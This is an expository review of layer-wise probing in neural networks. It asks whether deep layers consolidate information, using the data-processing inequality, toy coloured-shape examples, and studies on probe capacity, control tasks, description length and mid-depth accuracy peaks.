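# Layer-wise probing and whether deep networks unify information in their deeper layers

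## Layers, probes and what consolidation can mean

Layer-wise probing is a family of methods for finding out what a neural network holds at each stage of its computation. A researcher runs many inputs through a trained network, records the numbers it produces at every stage, and trains a small separate model on each stage's numbers to predict some property of the input. The small models' scores, one per stage, form a curve over depth. Other studies instead measure how the recorded numbers vary from one input to the next. Researchers using either approach often conclude that information starts out scattered and becomes unified, or consolidated, in the deeper stages. But "consolidation" can refer to at least four different claims, and one can be true of a network while another is false.

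### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it produces for a given input is its representation of that input. A list of 512 numbers can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, so researchers often study representations geometrically, asking which inputs land near each other and in which directions they spread.

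Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one list of numbers, a vector, for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, and each block has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, as in the equations that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give for a block (leaving out a rescaling step):

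x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier blocks have added, and an addition stays there unless a later block cancels it. "The representation at layer 20" usually means the sum after twenty blocks, so a probe may succeed there by using information that layer 3 added.

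### Training a probe

A probe is the small separate model, and the standard kind is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, the study that introduced the method, define it as follows. Let h be the representation at some layer, and let the property have D possible values. The probe's prediction is

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row per value, b is a list of D offsets, and softmax turns the D resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b until the probe gives high probability to the correct value on a set of labelled examples. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers at many points in the same object: they take a reading and leave the thing they measure alone. The recipe has hardly changed since. *Stagewise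 and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes the same procedure, with a fresh linear probe for every depth of the residual stream.

In a transformer, the researcher also has to choose which vector to use as h. It can be the vector of one token, often the last, or the average of all the tokens' vectors. This choice determines whether a basic theorem about information applies.

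For a property with categories, such as colour, the usual score is accuracy on examples that the probe did not see in training. For a numerical property it is R squared, which Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, write as

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. On new data, a bad probe can score below 0. The score measures whether the probe can recover the property. Zhang and colleagues warn that it does not show whether the network uses the property.

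### Why depth cannot add information

A rising probing curve cannot mean that the amount of information is rising, because information theory rules that out. The argument requires only two definitions.

The entropy of a variable X is the average surprise in learning its value: H(X) is the sum, over all values x, of p(x) log₂ 1/p(x), in bits. Suppose a network sees a red square, a blue square, a red circle or a blue circle, each equally often. The identity of the stimulus then has an entropy of two bits, one for colour and one for shape. The mutual information between X and Y is

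I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after seeing Y. If a layer gives the colour away completely, its mutual information with colour is one bit. If it gives no hint, the figure is zero.

Now suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, so that whoever computes Z works from Y and never looks at X again. The data-processing inequality states that

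I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Scarlett (2025) proves the data processing inequality in *CS5275 Lecture 8*. Extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average, so H(X|Z) is at least H(X|Y,Z). Once Y is known, Z adds nothing about X, so H(X|Y,Z) equals H(X|Y). H(X|Z) is therefore at least H(X|Y), and subtracting each from H(X) gives I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). If each value of Y leads to a different value of Z, no information is lost and the two sides are equal.

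The complete state of a layer cannot hold more information about the input, or about any property of the input, than the complete state of the layer before it. In Alain and Bengio's example, whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it.

"Complete state" means everything that later layers can draw on. In a transformer, this is the residual stream across all token positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes as the only channel between the network's components. Some networks also feed the input directly into later layers. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) studied one such model, which generates human movement from a sentence and feeds that sentence into every layer. Its complete state includes both the activations and the text, so the bound has to include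 the text too.

The inequality allows a network to lose information, but networks vary in how much they lose. Language models seem to lose essentially none of the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in transformers which read left to right, under mild conditions on the starting weights and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. They then compared about five billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no pair whose vectors coincided. Their algorithm also rebuilt each of 100 prompts exactly from the vectors at all positions of a single layer of GPT-2 Small. Image networks seem to lose more. Spiridonov and colleagues tried to rebuild the input of each layer from its output with a linear decoder. Excluding layers whose filters cover a single pixel, seven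 of the nine networks started with an R squared near 1.0 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4 at their deepest layer. These figures understate how much information survives, because a linear decoder misses whatever the layer keeps in a nonlinear form.

Probe scores still rise with depth. Alain and Bengio noticed this apparent contradiction and correctly concluded that the layers make information easier for a linear classifier to use, rather than adding more of it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) extended the point in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showing that the vectors a language model computes for a sentence hold exactly as much information about, for example, its parts of speech as the sentence itself does. A probing study meant to measure anything else therefore needs a definition of "easy to extract". Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe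 Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, showed that a linear probe's estimate of mutual information can rise from layer to layer while the true quantity falls.

Ghorbani's results show that a linear probe can understate how much information a representation contains. They come from a second movement model, MDM, which receives the sentence only at its input. At every step, MDM estimates the finished motion from its last layer and its noisy input. A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on the best layer predicted how well balanced the final motion would be with an R squared of 0.84, against 0.72 for a linear probe on the estimate. With more flexible readouts, tuned the same way on both sides, the estimate scored 0.89 and the layer 0.86. The estimate therefore contained the information too, but partly in a form that a linear probe could not use.

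### The exception for single tokens

The inequality applies to complete states. A single token's vector is only part of a state, and it can gain information because attention copies material into it from other tokens. In the phrase "the square is red", the vector for "red" initially carries only that word and its position. After a block of attention, it can also carry the shape. The accuracy of a probe for shape on that vector would start at chance and rise, reflecting a real gain at that position. The phrase as a whole has gained no information, because the shape was already present in an earlier token.

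Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, observed something similar in a model they trained to fill in masked words. They sorted five million token vectors from each layer into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a vector's cluster reveals about the word it started from. This estimate fell through most of the network and then rose again in the top two layers. As they point out, a complete layer, meaning the vectors at all positions together, cannot regain lost information, so the extra information probably came from the surrounding words.

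In a left-to-right model, the same estimate simply declined with depth. This seems to conflict with the proof that the last token's vector identifies the entire prompt, including the current word. The likely explanation is that sorting vectors into 10,000 clusters discards fine differences that the network preserves. So even a falling estimate may reflect a change in how the information is encoded rather than a loss of it.

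Since the total cannot grow, a claim that information becomes unified with depth has to be a claim about its format or its location.

### Four meanings of consolidation

The four coloured shapes are enough to distinguish the claims. The table shows four invented layers that each represent a stimulus by one or two numbers. Each layer gives every stimulus its own point, so it holds the full two bits. The score for colour is the R squared of a linear probe whose target is +1 for red and −1 for blue.

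| Layer | Red square | Blue square | Red circle | Blue circle | Linear R² for colour | Directions for 98% of variance | Does colour's effect depend on shape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | No |
| Grid | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 2 | No |
| Stretched grid | (3, 0.3) | (−3, 0.3) | (3, −0.3) | (−3, −0.3) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Crossed grid | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | Yes |

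Information consolidates in the sense of becoming **easier to read** when a probe of a fixed kind recovers a property better from a deeper layer. A network that turns the line into the grid does this for colour. The colours alternate along the line, so no single cut-off separates red from blue. In the grid, the first number gives the colour, so the probe's score rises from 0.2 to 1. The stimuli also spread from one direction to two, so the layer that is easier to read is less compact.

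Consolidation can mean that a layer becomes **more compact**, with its variance concentrated in fewer directions. These can be counted by finding the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and taking as many as are needed to cover 98% of the variance. Spiridonov and colleagues use this count for the inputs to their layers. The grid needs two directions, but the stretched grid needs only one because colour now accounts for 9 of the 9.09 units of variance, or about 99%. Stretching only made one feature bigger and the other smaller. Colour and shape are as separate as before, and with no noise in the layer, a linear probe can still recover both perfectly.

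**Shared code.** Suppose the stimuli arrive sometimes as pictures and sometimes as phrases such as "red square". One layer might have four numbers, with pictures using the first two and phrases the last two. A probe trained on both would read colour in both without error, but a probe trained only on pictures would be at chance on phrases. In a layer with a shared code, the picture and the phrase are represented by the same point, so the picture probe works on phrases without retraining. Zhang and colleagues describe 2024 work on multilingual models by Wendler and colleagues, in which the middle layers handled meaning in an English-centred space and the final layers turned back towards the target language. If that is right, the code is most nearly shared in the middle layers, and the deepest layers undo some of the sharing.

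**Joint coding.** In the grid, changing red to blue moves the point two steps to the left whatever the shape. The code is additive because each feature contributes separately. In the crossed grid, the same change moves a square down and a circle up, so the contribution of colour depends on shape. The second number of that layer carries no information about colour on its own but determines it once the shape is known, as in the exclusive-or example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*.

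The crossed grid has the same four points as the grid, with the stimuli in different places, so a count of directions would show no difference. A linear probe's score for colour would drop from 1 to 0, and a researcher who had only that curve might report that the network had discarded colour, when it had combined colour with shape. But a linear probe can now separate the red square and blue circle from the other two stimuli, which no linear probe can do on the grid.

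Shared and joint codes can be incompatible. Suppose we treat shape as the form in which colour is presented. The grid then has a shared code for colour, because red differs from blue in the same way for squares and circles. The crossed grid lacks that shared code because its joint code makes the difference between red and blue depend on shape.

When people say that a network integrates information, they usually seem to mean joint coding, and often also that the network uses the joint code to produce its output. A probe on a frozen layer, whatever its score, does not test whether the network uses the code.

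## Studies that train a probe at every layer

The belief that networks unify information in their deeper layers owes much to the first probing studies, in which probe accuracy rose at almost every layer. Alain and Bengio trained probes on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, to predict the same 1,000 ImageNet classes that the networks were trained to predict. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of new images. The error was 94% after the first block, 57% after the twelfth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once between blocks, by one percentage point.

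Probes on Inception v3 improved just as steadily with depth, although the comparison between layers was rougher. Some of its layers hold hundreds of thousands of numbers per image, too many for a probe of reasonable size, so Alain and Bengio gave every probe 1,000 numbers picked at random. This was a quarter of the numbers in the smallest layers but fewer than one in 400 in the largest.

They attributed the rise to how the network is trained. The output of such a network is a linear classifier on the last layer, so training directly pushes that layer towards linear separability, meaning that flat boundaries can divide the classes. They called the improvement in the earlier layers "purely an indirect consequence" of that push. If this explanation is right, the curve rises because the probe and the network have the same task, and it could have a different shape for a property that the network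 wasn't trained to predict.

Probe accuracy can rise with depth even in an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit classifier with random weights, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The biggest improvement came at the first step that sets negative numbers to zero.

### Linguistic properties in BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, offered a different kind of test. It learned mainly by filling in missing words, and nobody trained it to label grammar. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed it for eight kinds of linguistic information, from parts of speech up to coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). The evidence for a label may lie across several layers, so they gave each probe a weighted mix of all the layers up to some depth. They wrote Δ(ℓ)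 for the gain in score from adding layer ℓ to the mix, and computed an expected layer for each task:

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

The expected layer is the average layer number, from layer 1 to the last, weighted by the gain in probe score at each layer. It is low if most of the gain comes in the early layers. Tenney and colleagues reported that the tasks followed the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline: parts of speech, then phrases, then grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and then coreference.

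The pipeline was only approximate even in their own results. Syntactic information tended to sit in a few layers, while semantic information extended over nearly the whole network, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that meaning consolidates in the top layers. The steps could also occur out of order in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probe for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the one being acted on.

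The order also depends on which examples the researcher tests. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, sorted examples by context length, the distance between the first and last token that a label concerns. Within each range of lengths, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities (the names of people, places and organisations). But when all the dependency examples were nine tokens or longer and all the entity examples were three to five tokens long, dependencies had the higher expected layer. By varying the mix of lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues could put seven tasks into 196 different orders.

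In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the original figures from Tenney and colleagues. The expected layer correlates very strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.93). Tenney and colleagues had also measured the average depth of the layers that a probe weights most heavily when it can use all of them, but this correlates with the pipeline order only weakly (r = 0.32). For all eight tasks, the largest single gain came within the first four layers, so the differences in expected layer come largely from how long the smaller gains continue afterwards.

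Niu and colleagues then trained their own probe on ten tasks, with 20 random starting points and 30 rounds of training for each. Surface properties such as sentence length were found in lower layers than the rest. But the rank correlation with depth was only 0.13 for syntactic versus semantic tasks, and the layer that mattered most varied across sentences and random starting points. They judged the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive".

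McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, cite this work as evidence that layer effects may be artefacts of position and training dynamics. Niu and colleagues concluded only that the layer results are unstable and the order unproven, which is a somewhat weaker claim. But McGovern and colleagues' own experiments contain a clear case of a misleading curve. They probed a small Llama 3 model for rhetorical parallelism in Augustine's sermons. Given one passage, the probe had to rank others by how closely they echoed its structure. Its score, where 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.74 in the first layers to above 0.90 in the later ones.

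The rising curve may mostly reflect how easily a probe can detect that two passages are close together, rather than a network gradually building up an abstract literary property. Parallel passages usually are close together, and a ranking by distance alone, with no network, scored 0.98. For parallels between separate stories, where distance doesn't help, the probe's score stayed at 0.33 to 0.35 in every layer.

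### When a middle layer beats the last

By 2025 there was also good evidence that many curves stop rising before the last layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last, with average improvements of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The tasks include clustering and reranking as well as classification, so not all of these are probing results. They still count against the assumption that all the useful information ends up in the last layer.

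Image networks seemed to behave differently. Skean and colleagues probed five vision transformers on ImageNet, and in four of them probe accuracy improved all the way to the last layer. The exception, AIM, had been trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. Skean and colleagues concluded that this style of training, rather than the difference between text and images, produces the peak at mid-depth. They suggested that the last layer becomes too specialised for its training task. This fits well with Alain and Bengio's explanation, in which the last layer also suits the training task and helps a probe only if the probe's task is similar.

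ImageNet, though, is close to what many vision models see in training, and tests on less familiar images gave a different picture.

### Which layer, and which part of the block

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 144,000 linear probes. Nearly 90,000 of them covered 15 vision models and 18 image datasets, and the rest covered nine language models and 24 text-classification tasks. Layer-wise studies usually read the residual stream after each block. Odonnat and colleagues read eight places inside every block, averaged the vectors of all the ordinary tokens at each place, and compared the result with the standard choice:

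gain(layer, place) = accuracy(layer, place) − accuracy(last layer, residual stream)

In the language models, the best depth averaged 60%, with around 70% in the Qwen3 family and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Changing the depth alone helped little. The residual stream at 60% depth beat the last layer by about half a point on average, and was 1.1 points worse in the smallest Llama model. The input to the feed-forward part, which is the residual stream after a rescaling step, worked much better. At 60% depth, it beat the standard choice in all nine models, by 2.4 points on average.

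Rescaling the vectors within a single block improved the probe's results more than moving from the last layer to 60% depth. This matters for claims about consolidation because, by the data-processing inequality, rescaling cannot add information to the stream. It only makes the vectors easier for a linear probe to read after averaging, possibly because a few tokens with very large vectors can dominate a plain average and rescaling evens them out.

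In the vision models, the best place to probe was usually the inner activations of the feed-forward part, which gave the highest accuracy in 65% of the 270 model-dataset pairings, against 6% for the residual stream. Probing these activations in the last block, with no search over depth, recovered 42% of the largest available gain, while searching for the best depth in the residual stream recovered 32%. These activations generally have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a probe on them has more weights to fit, which may account for part of their lead. The largest gains are also upper bounds, because Odonnat and colleagues picked each best place by its accuracy on the test data.

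Probing somewhere other than the last layer's residual stream helped much more on some datasets than on others. Odonnat and colleagues measured a dataset's transfer difficulty as the standard probe's average error across all the models. The gain from probing the best place in the network rose with difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.87. In a DINOv2 model with 307 million parameters, for example, the gain was 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, and 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of line drawings. Some of this correlation arises because there is less room for improvement on easy datasets. The standard probe was already right on 99% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the gain there could be at most one point.

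Two controlled experiments by Odonnat and colleagues are more convincing. In the first, they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted copies. As the corruption grew more severe, the best layer for probing moved earlier. Limited room for improvement cannot explain this shift. In the second, they probed a model before and after further training on a new set of images. When these images differed substantially from the original training data, probe accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer before the further training, but rose all the way to the final layers afterwards.

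So the same network can produce either curve. Further training restored the steady rise that Alain and Bengio had seen, apparently for the reason they gave. Next-patch prediction cannot fully explain a mid-depth peak, because Odonnat and colleagues found one on Quickdraw even in DINOv3, which is not trained that way. An earlier study of vision transformers, *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), attributes weaker deep layers mainly to the mismatch between training and test data. Odonnat and colleagues are more cautious about their comparisons across datasets and model families, which differ in many other ways, and call those findings observational.

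### Reading several layers at once

If probe accuracy peaks at different depths for different tasks, a probe might do better by combining many layers. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) built a probe that learns how much weight to give each layer, and tested it on nine vision transformers and 20 datasets. The probe received two vectors from every layer: the summary token, which the model uses to represent the whole image, and the average over the image patches. It was on average 5.5 points more accurate than a linear probe on the last layer's summary token. It relied mostly on the last layers for everyday photographs, and more on the middle layers for satellite images and facial expressions. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that task-relevant information is spread across the whole network.

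Part of that improvement comes from the better probe. The same attentive probe, restricted to the last layer, gained 1.8 points on average across the 20 datasets, so access to the other layers added about 3.7. But another probe in the study, which also used only the last layer but could attend to all of its tokens, gained 5.3 points, nearly as much as the probe that read all the layers.

On the task of reading house numbers, a linear probe on the last layer's summary token was right 56% of the time. Combining all the layers added 27 points, and attending to every token of the last layer added 30. The last layer had kept the information at individual positions in the image, but the summary token did not make it available. A researcher who probed only that token might have concluded that the network had discarded the digits.

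Combining layers helped more in other cases. When the probe had to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, combining layers added 6.9 points, while attending to every token of the last layer added only 1.9. The every-token probe's results also varied more between datasets. The evidence therefore suggests that useful information is spread over layers for some tasks and over token positions for others.

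Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, accounted for the overlap between layers when choosing which to combine. Their method adds layers one at a time. For each candidate, it removes the part that a linear fit on the already chosen layers can predict, then measures how much of the remaining error the rest of the candidate can explain. The score also favours layers whose variance is spread evenly over many directions. They report that the best combination is rarely the last layer alone, and that useful information neither rises nor falls steadily with depth.

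Depth cannot add information, so when a linear probe reads a mix of layers, a complete later layer can contribute only a format that is easier to read. Earlier layers can also contribute easier formats, along with details that the later layers have lost. If the probe benefits from combining earlier and later layers, that improvement alone does not show whether the earlier layers supplied an easier format or lost details.

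### Reasoning, recall and the late layers

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) explicitly interprets the study's layer-wise results as consolidation. Nabi ran 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions, matched for length, through Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers. At each layer, Nabi computed two directions that might separate the groups: d, the difference between the groups' average representations, and w, the weights of a linear probe. Each direction alone, at its best layer, classified 99.75% of the examples correctly.

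Nabi then measured the cosine between d and w, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was about 0.99 in the first layer, fell to roughly 0.75 around layer 15, and recovered to 0.85–0.89 in the late layers. Nabi writes that the recovery is consistent with information being consolidated into a narrower, task-specific subspace, but treats this only as a "descriptive observation".

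The caution is justified because both directions separated the groups almost perfectly in the middle layers but pointed noticeably different ways. Near-perfect classification therefore did not determine a unique direction. The stretched grid from the earlier table, with red far to the right and blue far to the left, shows how easily this happens. The horizontal direction separates the colours, but so does a direction tilted 60 degrees from it, and the cosine between the two is only 0.5.

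The late recovery has an ordinary explanation as well. Suppose each group forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, and both clouds have the same shape, which a covariance matrix Σ describes. The best linear separator is then

w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

If the clouds are round, w points along d. If they are stretched at an angle to d, w turns away from d, because a good separator gives little weight to directions in which each group varies a lot. Agreement between d and w therefore depends on the shape of the clouds, and it can rise even when the layer occupies as many dimensions as before and codes every feature separately.

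The deeper layers also had little left to consolidate, since both directions separated the two groups nearly perfectly from the first layer on, and a classifier that used only weighted word counts told them apart with 96% accuracy. Nabi also compared the model with a version that had undergone further reinforcement learning. The separating directions in the two versions had an average cosine of only about 0.45, yet the best probes performed almost identically, so the flat score curves alone would not have revealed the reorganisation.

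A layer curve shows how easily a probe can read something from each layer under particular conditions. In Odonnat and colleagues' results, for example, linear probes on the token-averaged residual stream of Llama 3 8B are 1.3 points more accurate at 60% depth than at the last layer, averaged over 24 text-classification tasks. A different task, data distribution or pooling rule could move the peak. These results don't establish that the model consolidates meaning at 60% depth, because that would be a claim about compactness, shared codes or joint coding, and the probes tested none of these.

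## How the probe itself can produce the layer curve

A probing score depends on the probe as well as on the layer. A layer curve can therefore be distorted by the probe's capacity, which is how complex a function it can learn. A probe with too much capacity can compute a property from simpler information that the layer only passes along, while one with too little can miss a property that the layer encodes in a form that is hard to extract.

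The four invented layers of coloured shapes show how much the choice of probe matters. A linear probe for colour scored 0.2, 1, 1 and 0 on them. A probe with a hidden layer (two linear steps with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero) can score 1 on all four. If a network passed through these four formats in order, a researcher using the linear probe would report a curve that rises and then falls to 0, while one using the probe with a hidden layer would report a flat line.

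### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure what a probe can learn without help from the representation. They probed ELMo, a language model with a layer of word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) and two further layers that take context into account. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each distinct word and applied it to every occurrence, whatever the context. "Run" might always count as an adjective. No rule of grammar predicts such labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

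selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra capacity added 0.1 points on the real task, which tests grammar, and 21.6 points on the control task, which tests memorising. The usual way to restrain such probes is dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

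The choice of score also changed the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first contextual layer than on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer. Since most words are usually used as one part of speech, that alone could explain the higher accuracy.

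The method assumes that the control score measures only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear classifier's control accuracy was 49% on the trained model and 36% on the random one. For a probe with a hidden layer, it was 70% and 46%. Since the probes were the same, the difference must come from the representations.

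They also tried a third method, which trains a prefix of artificial tokens that leads GPT-2 itself to output the label. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, but judging by results on the random network, it was also the least able to learn the task by itself. It scored only 13% there on real parts of speech, barely above the score from always guessing the most common label, while the two ordinary probes scored 39% and 48%.

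This objection is especially serious for layer curves. Researchers normally fit the same kind of probe to every layer, so capacity stays constant and any change in control accuracy must come from differences between the layers. In ELMo, control accuracy falls by 6.0 points from the first contextual layer to the second, and real accuracy falls by 0.6. The whole gain in selectivity therefore comes from word identity becoming harder to read, so it is weak evidence that the second layer represents grammar better.

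### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort it takes to reach it. Suppose Alice has a set of representations with their labels, and Bob has only the representations. If they share a probe p, Alice can send Bob the labels at a cost in bits of

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

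which is just the probe's total prediction loss. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so a fair count has to include the cost of giving him one. Voita and Titov count it in two ways.

Their variational code charges for the weights directly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, and a weight that needs little precision costs few bits. Their online code sends the labels in blocks instead. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train a probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue:

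L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

The code is short if the probe can learn the property from a few examples and long if it has to memorise, even when its final accuracy is excellent.

On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that the layer encodes random labels better than grammatical ones. Description length gave the correct order, with an online code of 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs, and description length did so for none.

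Description length also gave a more stable ranking of the layers than accuracy did. With one random starting point, the probe's accuracy was 97.48% on the first contextual layer and 97.31% on the second. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, so a researcher could have reported either a fall or a rise. The two layers' description lengths differed clearly for every starting point, and the first layer always ranked higher, the opposite of the ranking by selectivity.

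### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues, whose proof about sentence vectors came up earlier, drew a very different conclusion from the capacity problem. If probing is meant to estimate mutual information, then every probe gives an underestimate:

I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average loss)

Here R is the representation and Y the property. The strongest probe gives the tightest bound, so deliberately choosing a weak one only makes the estimate worse. This argument implies that layer curves are mostly uninteresting, because an ideal probe on complete layers could only produce a flat or falling curve.

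Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but reject the goal. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. They therefore measure usable information, which depends on a chosen family V of probes. Let H_V(Y|R) be the lowest average loss that any probe in V can achieve when it reads R, and H_V(Y) the lowest when it reads nothing. Then

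I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

V-information measures how much information about a property the probes in a family V can extract from a layer. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information and cannot rise with depth, but it can rise if V contains only linear probes. Choosing V therefore means adopting a hypothesis about how the network stores the property.

This seems the better answer for questions about consolidation, because "easier to read" is a claim about format. It also means that a layer's readability is always relative to a family of probes. Current advice tends to favour simple families. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend the least expressive probe that works, along with control tasks and results from several random starting points.

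### Why a limited probe can peak in the middle

Choi and colleagues use the same lower bound to explain the mid-depth peak that many studies report. A probe's estimate at any layer is the true mutual information minus a shortfall, which is the information the probe cannot extract. The true information cannot rise with depth, but the shortfall often shrinks because the layers make the classes easier to separate linearly. Suppose the true information at an early, a middle and a late layer is 1.00, 0.95 and 0.80 bits, and the shortfall is 0.60, 0.20 and 0.15 bits. The estimates are then 0.40, 0.75 and 0.65 bits. They peak at the middle layer, even though the early layer contains the most information and the probe extracts the largest share of a layer's information at the late layer.

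They tested this on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers. When linear probes had to recognise 76 spoken words, the estimate peaked in the middle layers. Probes with a hidden layer of 1,000 units gave higher estimates. Retraining all the network's remaining layers, in effect as one large probe, gave even higher estimates. The later layers had therefore kept more information about the words than the linear probes could extract.

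The large probe also had a capacity problem. It uses the layers above the one being probed, so it shrinks with depth, and its estimate dropped steeply near the top. Task difficulty mattered too. Linear probes showed no mid-depth peak for 99 speech sounds, and the peak for words faded as Choi and colleagues removed the rarer words.

They also prove that if a linear boundary separates two equally common classes with margin d, the probe's estimate is off by less than e^(−d). But d is measured in the probe's output, so doubling the probe's weights doubles it. With unlimited weights, even a tiny separation between the classes can make this bound arbitrarily small. The size of the separation matters only if something limits the weights, such as a penalty or a short training run. Most probes have one or the other.

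### How feature scale changes a penalised probe's score

A common choice is the ridge probe, a linear probe that pays for large weights. Take a feature z that is +1 or −1 equally often, and suppose a layer writes it, without noise, as a single number x = az. The amplitude a is the feature's scale. A ridge probe with penalty 0.1 chooses the weight w that minimises

average of (z − wx)² + 0.1w²

Substituting x = az turns this into (1 − wa)² + 0.1w². Setting the derivative to zero gives w = a/(a² + 0.1), so the prediction is

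wx = z · a²/(a² + 0.1)

The probe gets the sign right but shrinks the prediction towards zero. Since z has a variance of 1, the score is

R² = 1 − (0.1/(a² + 0.1))²

| Amplitude a | Prediction when z = 1 | R² | Accuracy | Information about z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 100% | 1 bit |
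| 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 1 bit |

If a network only makes this feature 26% larger at each layer, the amplitude goes from 0.1 to 1 over ten layers, and R² climbs smoothly from 0.17 to 0.99. The feature was linear, separate and complete from the start, even though the curve looks like consolidation. Amplitude also affects the probe's scores within a single layer. On the stretched grid, where colour has an amplitude of 3 and shape 0.3, this probe scores 1.00 for colour and 0.72 for shape, although an unpenalised probe would recover both perfectly.

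Scale doesn't affect classification accuracy here because accuracy depends only on the sign of the prediction, but it can when there is noise from other sources. The effect of a given penalty also depends on the program used. If the program sums squared errors instead of averaging them, the same penalty has less influence as the number of examples grows.

The usual remedy is to standardise, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) standardises the inputs to its ridge probe, using standard deviations computed from training examples only, and scores the probe by accuracy. In the one-coordinate example, standardising makes every amplitude 1 and every R² 0.99.

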